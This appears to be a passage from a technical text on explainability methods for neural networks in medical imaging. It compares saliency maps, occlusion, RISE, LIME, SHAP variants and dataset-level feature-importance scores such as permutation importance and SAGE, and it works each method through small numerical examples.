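Two people can apply the same method to the same network and image and still get different saliency maps, for example because they chose different baselines or different classes to explain. Most studies explain the class that the network predicted, but Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, explain the true label, even when the network predicted a different one. This can help a developer, but it isn't possible in a clinic, where nobody knows the true label yet.

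Grad-CAM can produce a clear heatmap for a class even when the network gives that class a very low probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 per cent. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, although the probability of that class had fallen to about $10^{-20}$. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also shows that a heatmap can mislead readers who don't see the probability with it.

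Computing the map from an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but earlier layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse as they moved towards the input. Ozer and colleagues use NormGrad, which can combine several layers into one map.

A map can also depend heavily on how the method treats signs. NormGrad multiplies gradients by activations at each cell, as HiResCAM does, but keeps only the overall size of the result. In the two-by-two example with uneven gradients, where HiResCAM gave −4 and 4, NormGrad would colour both corners equally. For plain gradients, Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps of ordinary photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. They found signs informative for handwritten digits, which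 are always white on black. Medical images are often closer to the digits. In the multiple sclerosis scans, absolute values would have erased the contrast between the lesion and its surroundings. However, a negative gradient means that the score would rise if the pixel were darker, which isn't necessarily evidence against the diagnosis, because the pixel may already be quite dark.

The colour scale also affects how a saliency map looks. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, the rest of the map can look almost black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Another common step is to rescale each map so that its highest value becomes 1, which gives every image a bright red spot, even a healthy one. Spagnolo and colleagues kept the original values. The median peak was 2.00 for lesions that the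 network found correctly and 0.47 for randomly chosen volumes without lesions. Rescaling each map separately would have removed that difference.

Finally, a threshold turns the heatmap into a region. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15 per cent of the map's maximum value and drew a box around the largest connected piece. On the enlarged two-by-two map, this rule gives a box about two thirds as wide as the image. With a 50 per cent threshold, the box would cover half the image's width.

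## How occlusion, LIME and SHAP measure importance by changing the input

A gradient describes the effect of a very slight change to a pixel. Other methods make larger changes, called perturbations. They hide part of the image, run the network again and compare the outputs. Most need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they also work on a commercial product whose internals are secret. The scores depend considerably on the choice of which parts to hide, what to put in their place, and how to turn many outputs into one score per part.

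### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion hides one region at a time. The region's score is the resulting fall in the output,

$$\Delta_R = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for the class and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the image with region $R$ covered. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square that they slid across each photograph. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

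A small square may cover too little of a lesion to change the output, while a large one gives much the same score to everything near the lesion. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on one photograph and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The method also takes many runs of the network, one for each position of the square. A square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

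Occlusion fails when evidence is redundant, as in the earlier example of white patches in both lungs. Suppose a scan has three regions that each show enough disease for a diagnosis. The network's output is 0.9 if at least one of them is visible and 0.1 if none is. Covering any one region leaves the output at 0.9, so all three get a score of 0.

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, avoids this by hiding many parts at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and run the network on each. The map is a weighted average of the masks, with the network's outputs as weights:

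$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ leaves pixel $\lambda$ visible and 0 if it hides it, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the share of masks that leave a pixel visible. Masking each pixel independently could change the network's output in odd ways, and would allow far too many possible masks to sample well. Petsiuk and colleagues instead hid each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with probability one half, enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps were still noisy.

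*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the smoothing, a pixel's score in RISE is the average output over the masks that leave it visible. In the example, each of the three useful regions scores 0.9. A fourth region with no bearing on the diagnosis scores 0.8, because a random mask hides all three useful regions one time in eight. RISE does pick out the three regions, but because an irrelevant region can score as high as 0.8, only the differences between scores within a map can be interpreted.

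### How LIME fits a linear model to one prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also hides random parts of the image, then summarises the results with a simple model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for any classifier. For an image, it works as follows.

1. Cut the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
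2. Make many altered copies. In each one, keep a random subset of the superpixels and paint the others with a fill colour. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which superpixels are visible.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its probability for the class.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from $z$, using only a few superpixels.

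The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,x_z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x_z$ is the altered copy, $D$ is its distance from the original, and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model that uses more than $K$ superpixels. Finding the best $K$ exactly would take too long, so they select them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fit the remaining ones by ordinary least squares.

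In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, Google's Inception network classified a picture containing an acoustic guitar, giving "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME's superpixels for "electric guitar" included the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this should increase trust in the network, even though its top answer was wrong, because the mistake was reasonable. They are judging plausibility, and their argument assumes that LIME's linear model is faithful to the network.

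The LIME software that most people use differs from the original LIME paper in several ways. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default settings.

| Choice | Original paper | Default software |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | Grey | The superpixel's own mean colour |
| Random copies | Draw how many superpixels to keep, then which | Toss a coin for each superpixel |
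| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine, computed on the list $z$ |
| Linear fit | Lasso, then least squares on $K$ superpixels | Ridge regression on all superpixels, which shrinks coefficients slightly |

The default number of copies is 1,000, and typical photographs have about 60 superpixels.

For the scan with three regions, there are only eight possible masks, so a linear model can be fitted to all of them. Leave out the weights and the penalty. When region 1 is visible, the output is 0.9 in all four masks. When it is hidden, the output is 0.9 in three masks and 0.1 in the fourth, an average of 0.7. The coefficient is the difference, 0.2, and it is the same for the other two regions. The whole fitted model is

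$$g(z) = 0.5 + 0.2\,(z_1+z_2+z_3)$$

The linear model predicts 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 for zero, one, two and three visible regions, while the true outputs are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Its prediction for the original image, 1.1, is not a valid probability because it exceeds 1. The model accounts for only 43 per cent of the variation in the outputs, because a straight line can't represent the rule that any one visible region is enough for a high output. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest reporting how well the linear model fits.

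Garreau and Mardaoui prove that when the kernel is very wide, LIME's coefficient approaches twice the difference between the average output with the superpixel visible and the average output overall. Here that is $2 \times (0.9 - 0.8) = 0.2$. RISE estimates the first of these averages, so the two methods would rank the regions in the same order if they used the same superpixels, masks and fill.

### What changes a LIME explanation

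LIME can only score the superpixels it is given, so the segmentation limits what it can find. *LIMEcraft*, a 2021 study prompted by work on medical images, found that automatic segmentation favours sharp boundaries and that noise can greatly alter the superpixels. Its method lets users draw the regions by hand, for example on skin lesions. The patches are then more meaningful, but the explanation can only be as fine, or as unexpected, as the user's drawing allows. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on malaria images and found that quickshift, LIME's default, marked more irrelevant areas than the alternatives.

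Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested how segmentation affects the consistency of LIME. They repeated LIME with new random masks on a network that sorts scanned documents, and computed the rank correlation between the results. It averaged 0.43 with quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC, another common algorithm, and 0.98 with a plain 4-by-4 grid. The grid has only 16 coefficients to estimate, which must explain part of its advantage. When they combined boxes around the text with ever finer grids, consistency fell from 0.84 to 0.62. A coarse segmentation is therefore an easy way to get stable explanations, but they aren't necessarily useful. A single superpixel covering the whole image would give a perfectly stable explanation that couldn't show which parts of the image matter.

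They also found that the network relied partly on identification codes printed on the documents. LIME often failed to show this shortcut with ordinary superpixels, but revealed it when the segmentation followed the text. The hospital marker on an X-ray poses the same problem, because if it shares a superpixel with part of the shoulder, the heatmap will colour both.

Some predictions depend on a property of the whole image, so no set of patches can explain them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". A medical equivalent would be a network that responds to the overall exposure of an X-ray.

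The fill colour matters because LIME measures the difference between a superpixel and its replacement. For a linear network with a weight $\lambda_u$ on each pixel, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the coefficient of superpixel $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-\bar{x}_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel and $\bar{x}_u$ is the fill. Take a uniformly white patch of lung with 100 pixels of brightness 0.8, each with a weight of 0.01. With a black fill, its coefficient is 0.8. With the default fill, the patch's own mean colour, nothing changes when LIME "hides" the patch, and the coefficient is 0. Real networks are not linear, but a solid white area in a lung is a common sign of disease, and it is exactly the kind of patch that the default fill barely alters.

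Changing the fill colour does not always help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple fills on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them. The shape of a painted-over superpixel can reveal what was there. When they used an inpainting network, which fills the gap with plausible content, LIME did rank the plaster first. But inpainting can also restore the thing it should remove. In a photograph of rose hips, the network redrew the fruit from slivers left at the edges of the mask, until the researchers widened the mask by 8 pixels. On a scan, an inpainting network could similarly redraw a tumour from its rim.

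Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, warn that default settings developed on varied photographs may not suit brain scans, which all look much alike. A classifier trained on such similar images might be overly sensitive to any patch that looks out of place. Choosing a fill is also awkward in stained tissue. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, used black, although dark areas in these slides are often cell nuclei. To make the explanation depend less on segmentation, Costa da Silva added up the LIME maps from seven grids, which ranged from 9 to 576 squares.

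The kernel width controls how much the heavily masked copies count. In the default software, a copy with a fraction $t$ of its superpixels hidden gets the weight

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

In the example with three regions, only the mask that hides everything lowers the output, and its weight is just 0.0003. Fitting the eight masks with these weights gives each region a coefficient of about 0.0003, close to the occlusion result, instead of 0.2. A kernel width of 1 gives 0.16. With few superpixels, the kernel width can therefore determine whether the coefficients reflect redundant evidence. The width matters much less on a typical image. If the three regions are 3 of 60 superpixels, a copy can hide all of them and still show most of the image, and the default width gives each region about 0.19.

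### Why LIME gives different answers when rerun

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs fit the linear model to different data. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many runs of the network. Superpixels with similar coefficients can easily swap places in the ranking. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME heatmaps often changed with the random seed and with the number of copies. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a table of breast cancer data, selecting five features each time. LIME selected only three features consistently, and their order changed between runs.

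Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show an image for which the explanations from two random seeds overlapped by less than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, even with 16,384 copies. They trace this to the weights. Their version of LIME uses Euclidean distance with a width of 0.25, so each hidden superpixel multiplies a copy's weight by $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. With 20 superpixels, a copy that hides half of them has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and only about 2 in 100,000 random copies hide fewer than two. Almost all the copies therefore have a negligible effect, the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, and the resulting ranking is mostly noise. Their remedy is to draw copies close to the original, which leads to the same final answer with far fewer copies.

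This explanation is convincing for that kernel, but the default software uses cosine distance, which gives a copy with half its superpixels hidden a weight of about 0.5. Reruns vary less with this setting. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME 10 times on each of 100 photographs with default settings and the same superpixels each time. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten superpixels averaged 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. Their inpainting version scored slightly lower, at 0.852, perhaps because the content generated to fill one gap depends on which other parts are hidden. The claim that LIME is unstable therefore means little without the distance, kernel width, segmentation and number of copies.

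### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a question about fairness. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute different amounts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of an input as the players and the network's output as the winnings. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are visible, and let $F$ be the set of all features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

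$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The formula can be read as a procedure that starts with all features hidden and reveals them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the probability that the features in $S$, and no others, are revealed before $i$.

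In the example with three regions, the first region to appear raises the output from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other two change nothing. Each region comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is $0.8/3 \approx 0.267$. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the model's output for the full image and for the blank one. Shapley values always add up to this difference, and this property is one of the axioms that together uniquely determine them.

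The three methods have now produced three different results for the same network and image. For comparison, a second network outputs 0.9 if all three regions are visible and 0.1 otherwise.

| Method | Any one region is enough | All three regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.8 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Occlusion measures the effect of removing one region while keeping the rest. A radiologist who suspects that a shadow is an artefact can use this number to check whether the network's diagnosis depends on it, and for the first network the correct answer is 0. The linear fit gives a region's average effect when each of the other regions has an even chance of being visible. The other two are both hidden a quarter of the time, so the coefficient is a quarter of 0.8, or 0.2. These coefficients need not add up to 0.8, because they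 are averages over altered images. Shapley values divide up the total, so three identical regions must each get a third of it.

The three methods correctly measure different things, but each leaves something out. The occlusion scores would suggest to a careless reader that the first network ignores all three regions. The linear fit and Shapley values don't give that impression, but they assign identical scores to the two networks, even though the first would still make the diagnosis after losing two regions and the second would fail after losing one. Using occlusion alongside either method would reveal this difference.

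Occlusion and SHAP can even disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, removing the fever raises the score from 2 to 5, so occlusion gives fever a score of −3. Its Shapley value is +1, the average of the 5 it adds if it comes first and the 3 it subtracts if it comes second. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit in this case and 52 in another, and found that their answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This shows that people find Shapley's division natural, which supports SHAP's plausibility, but it is not evidence about what a network uses.

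### What an absent pixel means

The formula requires the network's output when some features are absent, but an ordinary image network needs a value for every pixel. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partly hidden image as an average over what could be in the hidden part:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

If the left lung is hidden, SHAP defines the network's output as the average over all the left lungs that could plausibly go with the visible rest of the film. Estimating this average well would require a good model of chest X-rays, so SHAP approximates it in one of two ways. The first assumes that the hidden and visible parts are unrelated. It fills the gap with the corresponding pixels from other images, called the background set, and averages the outputs. The second also assumes that the network is linear, so it can fill the gap with average pixel values and run the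 network once. LIME's use of a fill colour is roughly equivalent to this second method.

Neither assumption is true of a scan. Ribs copied from another patient's scan won't line up with the visible ones, and the network may react to the seam. Shapley values are precisely defined, but here they are calculated from the network's outputs for images that no scanner would produce.

The background set also determines what the scores explain. Costa da Silva used 200 patches of tumour-free tissue as the background for a network that detects tumours in lymph nodes, so the scores explain how a patch differs from healthy tissue. If the network outputs 0.05 on average for that background and 0.95 for the patch, the scores must add up to 0.90. With a background that is half tumour and has an average output of 0.5, they would add up to 0.45 and could be distributed differently over the image.

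### Four ways to approximate SHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the network on every possible mask, which takes about a million runs for 20 superpixels and about $10^{30}$ for 100. All versions of SHAP for images therefore approximate the values, using quite different methods.

KernelSHAP uses LIME's procedure with different weights and no penalty. Lundberg and Lee prove that a linear fit to all the masks gives exact Shapley values if a mask with $|z|$ of $M$ superpixels visible has the weight

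$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the full image and the blank one, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on both. In the example, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. The linear model has to give 0.1 for the blank image and 0.9 for the full one, so each region gets 0.267 instead of the 0.2 from the unweighted fit. The model is still wrong for the masks in between. For example, it predicts 0.367 when one region is visible, but the network's output is 0.9.

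With 100 superpixels, SHAP gives a total weight of 1 to the masks that show a single superpixel, 1 to those that hide a single one, and only 0.04 to those that show exactly 50. LIME decides whether to show each superpixel by a coin toss, so almost all its masks show about half of them, and the two methods learn from very different images. When Lundberg and Lee repeated each method 200 times on two small decision trees, LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values. Using more copies would not have removed this difference, because LIME estimates a different quantity.

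KernelSHAP also varies between runs, because it samples the masks when there are too many to try. Drawing the background images at random adds more variation. Balve and Hendrix (2024), in *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, applied KernelSHAP to mammograms cut into 100 superpixels. On repeated runs for the same image, LIME's explanations differed substantially, while KernelSHAP's differed only subtly. Grad-CAM has no random step, so it gives the same map every time.

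DeepSHAP instead works backwards through the network, as DeepLIFT does. It calculates Shapley values for each small component, turns them into ratios like DeepLIFT's and multiplies these layer by layer. This helps most with components that have several inputs, such as max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of numbers. If the numbers are 5, 4 and 0 and the baseline is 0, a gradient gives all the credit to the 5. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because the second number would have supplied 4 of the 5 by itself. Each component's values can be exact, but chaining them is an approximation that treats the network as linear. In practice, software averages the result over a background set, as in Costa da Silva's study.

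GradientSHAP uses ordinary gradients. It picks a random image $x'$ from the background set and a random point on the straight line from $x'$ to the image $x$, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between the two images. The score is the average over many such draws:

$$\phi_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \alpha \text{ uniform on } [0,1]$$

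This is Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines. It comes close to SHAP values if the network is nearly linear between each background image and $x$ and the pixels are independent of one another. Otherwise it is better understood as a version of Integrated Gradients.

The partition explainer again hides regions of the image. It cuts the image in half, cuts each half in two, and continues down to small rectangles. It divides the credit between the two halves, then divides each half's share between its own parts, and so on. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. Blake and colleagues note that this method trades accuracy for speed.

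The position of the cuts can affect the scores. Suppose the first cut puts regions 1 and 2 on one side and region 3 on the other. Either side is enough for a diagnosis, so each side gets 0.4. Regions 1 and 2 split their side's 0.4 and get 0.2 each, while region 3 gets the full 0.4. The total is still 0.8, but region 3 looks twice as important as region 1 or region 2, even though all three have the same effect on the diagnosis. A first cut down the middle of a chest film would cause this if one lung had two patches and the other had one.

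| Version | What it scores | Backward pass or gradients | Main source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Superpixels | No | Which masks it samples |
| DeepSHAP | Pixels | Yes, with altered rules | Which background images the user picks |
| GradientSHAP | Pixels | Yes | Background images and points on the line |
| Partition explainer | Nested rectangles | No | Very little |

### SHAP is also drawn as a heatmap

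When SHAP is applied to an image, it gives every pixel or superpixel a score. Researchers display these scores as colours on the scan, which makes the result a saliency map, although medical papers often treat SHAP and saliency maps as different kinds of explanation. Balve and Hendrix coloured superpixels green or red according to whether they raised or lowered the output, with a separate map for each diagnosis. Costa da Silva took the absolute values of the pixel scores and rescaled them from 0 to 1, as with the other heatmaps in the study. That made the methods easier to compare, but the maps no longer distinguished evidence for a tumour from evidence against one.

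Explanation methods don't divide cleanly into those that use gradients and those that hide parts of the image, because SHAP has variants of both kinds. KernelSHAP hides parts of the image, but DeepSHAP is closer to DeepLIFT, and GradientSHAP is closer to Integrated Gradients. Tan and colleagues show that even SmoothGrad, a gradient method, amounts to fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on noisy copies of the image.

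Methods that change the input and methods that use gradients also sometimes give similar results. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's top five superpixels with those found by adding up Integrated Gradients within each superpixel. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap was 0.99 for a very simple network and 0.71 for one with 12 layers, both trained on tiny photographs. For Inception, a much larger network of the size that medical studies use, the overlap was 0.35, so the two methods usually shared two or three of the five superpixels. Chance would give about 0.05.

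A reader told only that a heatmap "was made with SHAP" therefore can't tell whether it shows scores for pixels or superpixels, whether the network was run on masked scans, or which images the scan was compared with.

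## Feature importance over a whole dataset

A SHAP explanation covers a single patient. Researchers can score a feature's importance over a whole dataset in several ways, but the scores become hard to interpret when features contain overlapping information.

### Shuffling one variable at a time

The best-known score is permutation importance. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees, but it works for any model, including neural networks.

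1. Run the trained model on a table of patients, preferably ones it has not seen before, and record its average error.
2. Shuffle one column, say age, so that each patient gets another patient's age. Leave the other columns and the correct diagnoses alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and record the average error again.
4. The rise in error is the importance of age. Put the ages back and move on to the next column.

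In symbols, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$PI_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

where $L$ is the error for one patient, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is patient $i$'s record after the shuffle. The result depends a little on chance, so *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for these scores, recommends averaging several shuffles. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two errors instead of subtracting them. On their scale, 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable and 2 means that shuffling it doubles the error.

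### Retraining, SHAP averages and SAGE

Another approach is to delete the variable, train a new model without it and see how much worse the new model predicts. This requires one training run per variable. It also measures something different, because the new model can learn to use a substitute. If a model relies on age but could have used menopausal status almost as well, deleting age and retraining will make age look unimportant. Fisher and colleagues call this score "algorithm reliance" because it describes the training procedure rather than any one model.

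Medical papers often use the mean absolute SHAP value, which averages the size of a feature's SHAP values over all patients:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\phi_j(x_i)|$$

A feature's mean absolute SHAP value measures how far the feature moves the model's output on average, whether or not the movement makes the output more accurate. If a network has overfitted to patients' record numbers, the record number could have a large mean absolute SHAP value. But its permutation importance on new patients would be near zero, or even negative if the network does better without it.

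SAGE applies the Shapley formula to accuracy instead. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features $S$ as the error it saves compared with giving everyone the average prediction:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f_\varnothing)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f_S(X_S))\big]$$

Here $f_S$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. If the average prediction has an error of 0.30 and the full model has an error of 0.10, the SAGE scores add up to the difference, 0.20. Covert and colleagues estimate the scores by sampling, which took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than averaging explanations of individual cases.

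### Scores read off the weights

An older family of scores looks only at a network's weights. It suits small networks with one hidden layer, where $w_{ih}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $h$ and $v_h$ is the weight from that unit to the output. Garson's method, from 1991, divides the size of each $v_h$ among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their weights. Olden's method, from the early 2000s, keeps the signs and adds up the products along each path:

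$$G_i\propto\sum_h |v_h|\,\frac{|w_{ih}|}{\sum_k|w_{kh}|},\qquad O_i=\sum_h w_{ih}v_h$$

Both take almost no computation, but neither runs the network on any data. Take two networks with one input each, where $\sigma$ is the usual S-shaped function:

$$f(x)=\sigma(x+1)-\sigma(x-1),\qquad g(x)=\sigma(x)-\sigma(x)$$

The first network could recognise a normal blood sodium level, since its output is highest when $x$ is 0 and falls on both sides. The second always outputs 0. Their weights are identical, so Olden's method gives the input a score of 0 in both networks, which is wrong for the first, and Garson's gives it full importance in both, which is wrong for the second. Covert and colleagues describe weight sizes as heuristics with no direct link to predictive power.

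### Why pixels are different

Averaging a feature's importance over a table works because a column such as "age" means the same thing in every row, whereas the same pixel position can show different anatomy in different chest films. If lung nodules can appear in a hundred places, averaging the heatmaps of a hundred patients gives each place about one per cent of the heat. The average mostly shows where nodules occur, even if the network relies completely on nodules. Averaging makes more sense when software has first aligned the images, for example by warping brain scans to a standard template, so that each position shows roughly the same anatomy in everyone.

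Even then, single pixels carry little information. Covert and colleagues scored the pixels of small pictures of handwritten digits, which are centred and similar in size. Permutation importance was noisy, with negative scores for many pixels in the middle of the picture. Deleting one pixel and retraining gave meaningless scores, because the neighbouring pixels made up for the loss. The researchers also retrained models on thousands of random sets of features and measured the correlation between each set's total importance and the model's performance. For SAGE, the correlation was 0.99 on a table of bank customers and 0.49 on the digits. For deletion and retraining, it was 0.98 on the bank customers and −0.45 on the digits.

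The usual solution in medicine is to turn the image into named variables first. The thyroid study *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy* uses ultrasound findings such as microcalcifications and irregular margins, which mean the same thing wherever they appear in the image. Other models take both images and named variables. *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* (Dash, Bewoor and colleagues, 2026) uses Grad-CAM++ heatmaps for scans and SHAP for clinical variables such as age and tumour grade.

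### Two identical features

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the correct answer is $x_1$. A model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ is always right, and so is a model that outputs the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Shuffling $x_1$ replaces it with an unrelated value $x_1'$. The first model's squared error becomes $(x_1'-x_1)^2$, which averages 2, the sum of the two variances. Shuffling $x_2$ doesn't change this model's error, so the importances are 2 and 0. The second model is off by half the difference when either feature is shuffled, so its squared error is a quarter as large and its importances are 0.5 and 0.5. A third model, $3x_1-2x_2$, is also always right, and its importances are 18 and 8.

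No amount of test data could show which of these models is better, yet their rankings differ. Fisher and colleagues therefore report the range of a variable's importance, from lowest to highest, across all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. For $x_1$ and linear models, the range starts at 0 and has no upper limit. They worked out how to compute the range for linear and kernel models but left neural networks as an open problem.

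The other scores treat the duplicates in different ways. Each pair in the table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The SHAP row is for the case where both features follow a normal distribution.

| Method | Model uses $x_1$ only | Model averages both |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each feature | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Delete each feature and retrain | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, hidden values from other patients | 0.80 and 0 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
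| SAGE as defined | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| SAGE, hidden values from other patients | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shuffle both features together | 2 for the pair | 2 for the pair |

SAGE as defined gives $x_2$ half the credit even in the model that ignores it, because knowing $x_2$ is enough to work out what the model will predict. This can happen even when the correlation is imperfect. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, give an example in which the outcome depends only on the first of two variables, and their correlation is 0.6. The formula gives the second variable 18 per cent of the credit, which they consider a false discovery. Covert and colleagues accept that this can happen and think it is sometimes desirable. In practice their software fills in hidden values from other patients, which brings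 the scores closer to what the model does. SAGE is also a poor guide to which variables a hospital could stop measuring, since it gives both duplicates 0.5 even though either could be dropped without losing information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns more generally that Shapley scores aren't automatically suitable for selecting features.

### Impossible patients

The three models agree whenever $x_1=x_2$, as in every real case, but shuffling creates cases where $x_1 \neq x_2$ and the models differ. Hooker and Mentch (2019) make this their main objection to permutation importance in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Zhou joined them for the 2021 journal version). If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column marks some men as pregnant. The importance score then depends on the model's outputs for kinds of patients that cannot appear in its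 training data.

They tested this on simulated data with ten features whose true effects they knew. Two had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and small neural networks ranked this pair above three other features with exactly the same effect, and often above one with a larger effect. Linear models ranked the features correctly. In another simulation, only $x_1$ affected the outcome, but a random forest's predictions for impossible combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ also depended on $x_2$, so shuffling $x_2$ raised the error.

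*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to SHAP, which also fills in hidden values from other cases. Its example is a linear regression with interaction terms, fitted to house prices in Boston. For a house with a predicted price of $6,000, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was $448,000. One of the altered records used to compute that value had a predicted price of about minus $1 million. The problem was much milder for a random forest trained on the same data.

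Reyero Lobo and colleagues partly defend plain shuffling. They argue that a well-trained model should learn to ignore a variable that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling it will correctly give a score near zero. But their argument excludes exact duplicates, and *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) points out that it also requires shuffled records to stay within the range of real data. Plain shuffling is also useful when two laboratory values normally move together but the machine measuring one of them can fail, because the score shows how much that failure would reduce the model's performance.

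### Conditional shuffling, retraining and grouping

Conditional permutation avoids most impossible cases by shuffling a variable only among patients who are similar in other respects. A woman's pregnancy status might be swapped with another woman's, but not with a man's. Borgonovo and colleagues use a variant that predicts each variable from the others and shuffles only the part left unexplained. In the Boston regression, this reduced the importance of land zoning from about 220 to 0.72. The first number was clearly inflated, since predicting the average price for every house would have given an error of only 84.

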